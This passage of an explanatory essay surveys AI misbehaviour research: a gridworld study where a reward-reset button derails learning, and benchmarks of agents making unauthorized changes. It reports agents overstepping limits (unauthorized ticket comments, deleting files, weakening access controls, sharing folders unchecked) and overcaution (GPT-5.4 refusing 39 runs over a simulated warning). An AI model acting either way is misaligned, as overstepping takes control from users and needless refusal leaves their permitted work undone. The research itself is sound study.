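A system can behave badly because its objective rewards the bad behavior, or because it failed to learn or carry out what the objective rewards. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that both problems are unavoidable in practice, because developers can't formally specify everything they want and training doesn't produce a system that fully satisfies even the objective they wrote. One way to tell the two apart is to work out which behavior would score highest. In the water example, draining the river scores highest, so the problem is the objective. In the tests with two targets, overshooting lowered the score, so the stated objective was not the problem. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open whether the models lacked the ability or had picked up a bad tendency in training.

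Metoyer (2026) could make this check exactly in *Satisfied, Not Solving* because the test used a much simpler system than a language model. A program had to learn to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It also had three artificial "needs" that grew over time, which it could relieve by seeing new places, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the program's total discomfort was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75. Any reduction in discomfort earned a reward, but the program could never earn more than 0.75 this way in one attempt, however often it relieved its needs.

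Some researchers have proposed limited rewards like this because they reduce the incentive to go to extremes. Metoyer then added a button that set all three needs to zero. The program learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. With the button, it ended up acting almost at random.

This outcome didn't earn the most reward available. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, earned about 0.98, while a program that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts at the settings used in the button experiments. On every one, the program could have scored at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal. That calculation assumes a view of the whole grid, and the program saw only a small part of it. However, it had learned the task with that limited view when there was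 no button.

The limit on the reward worked as designed, but the program still failed. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, it learned the task in every run. In a separate test with a penalty of 0.01, it learned the task in only 3 of 20 runs. A designer who checks only which behavior scores highest can therefore miss a failure that occurs during learning.

### Doing more than the user asked

When someone asks an assistant to move a meeting, they expect everything else to stay as it was. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether AI agents meet this expectation. Each of its 201 tasks, which involve email, calendars and support tickets, comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program checks whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it changed anything not on the list. In one task, the agent may move a meeting to 11 o'clock but may not send new invitations to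 outside partners. In another, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about the same problem.

Eleven language models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorized change. Success at the task was a poor guide to this, as five of the models show:

| Model | Achieved the goal | Made an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
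| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

The paper also reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, but this figure is misleading because it includes 45 tasks in which every run counted as successful. The requests in these tasks were ambiguous. In one, for example, the user wants to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The right response was to ask the user to clarify, so there was no goal to check. Without these tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

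More than half of the unauthorized changes came from the ambiguous tasks, where models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite written instructions to "ask a concise clarification question instead of guessing". These models either didn't recognize the ambiguity or didn't follow the instruction. The comment on the internal ticket is a different kind of failure, because nobody had told the agent to leave the ticket alone. It had to infer this from the request, just as the removal firm's worker has to infer that the sleeping dog should stay asleep.

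Some unauthorized changes are harmless, and some users might welcome the comment on the ticket. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents cause actual harm while completing an innocent task, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It calls this "harmful success" and notes that users may not look for damage when the task appears to have gone well.

These tests measure whether agents keep other things equal under ordinary working conditions, not extreme ones. *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks designed to provoke unsafe behavior, includes a more unusual condition in which some agents saw a warning that "Authentication is disabled", which was only a feature of the simulation. GPT-5.4 took the warning as a reason to stop and refused 39 task runs when it was connected to its tools by one piece of software, but it saw the same warning and carried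 on as normal when it was connected by another. Other agents in these tests made the opposite mistake, such as sharing entire folders without checking what was in them. An agent that stops at every unfamiliar sign would avoid some of that damage but leave a lot of harmless work undone.
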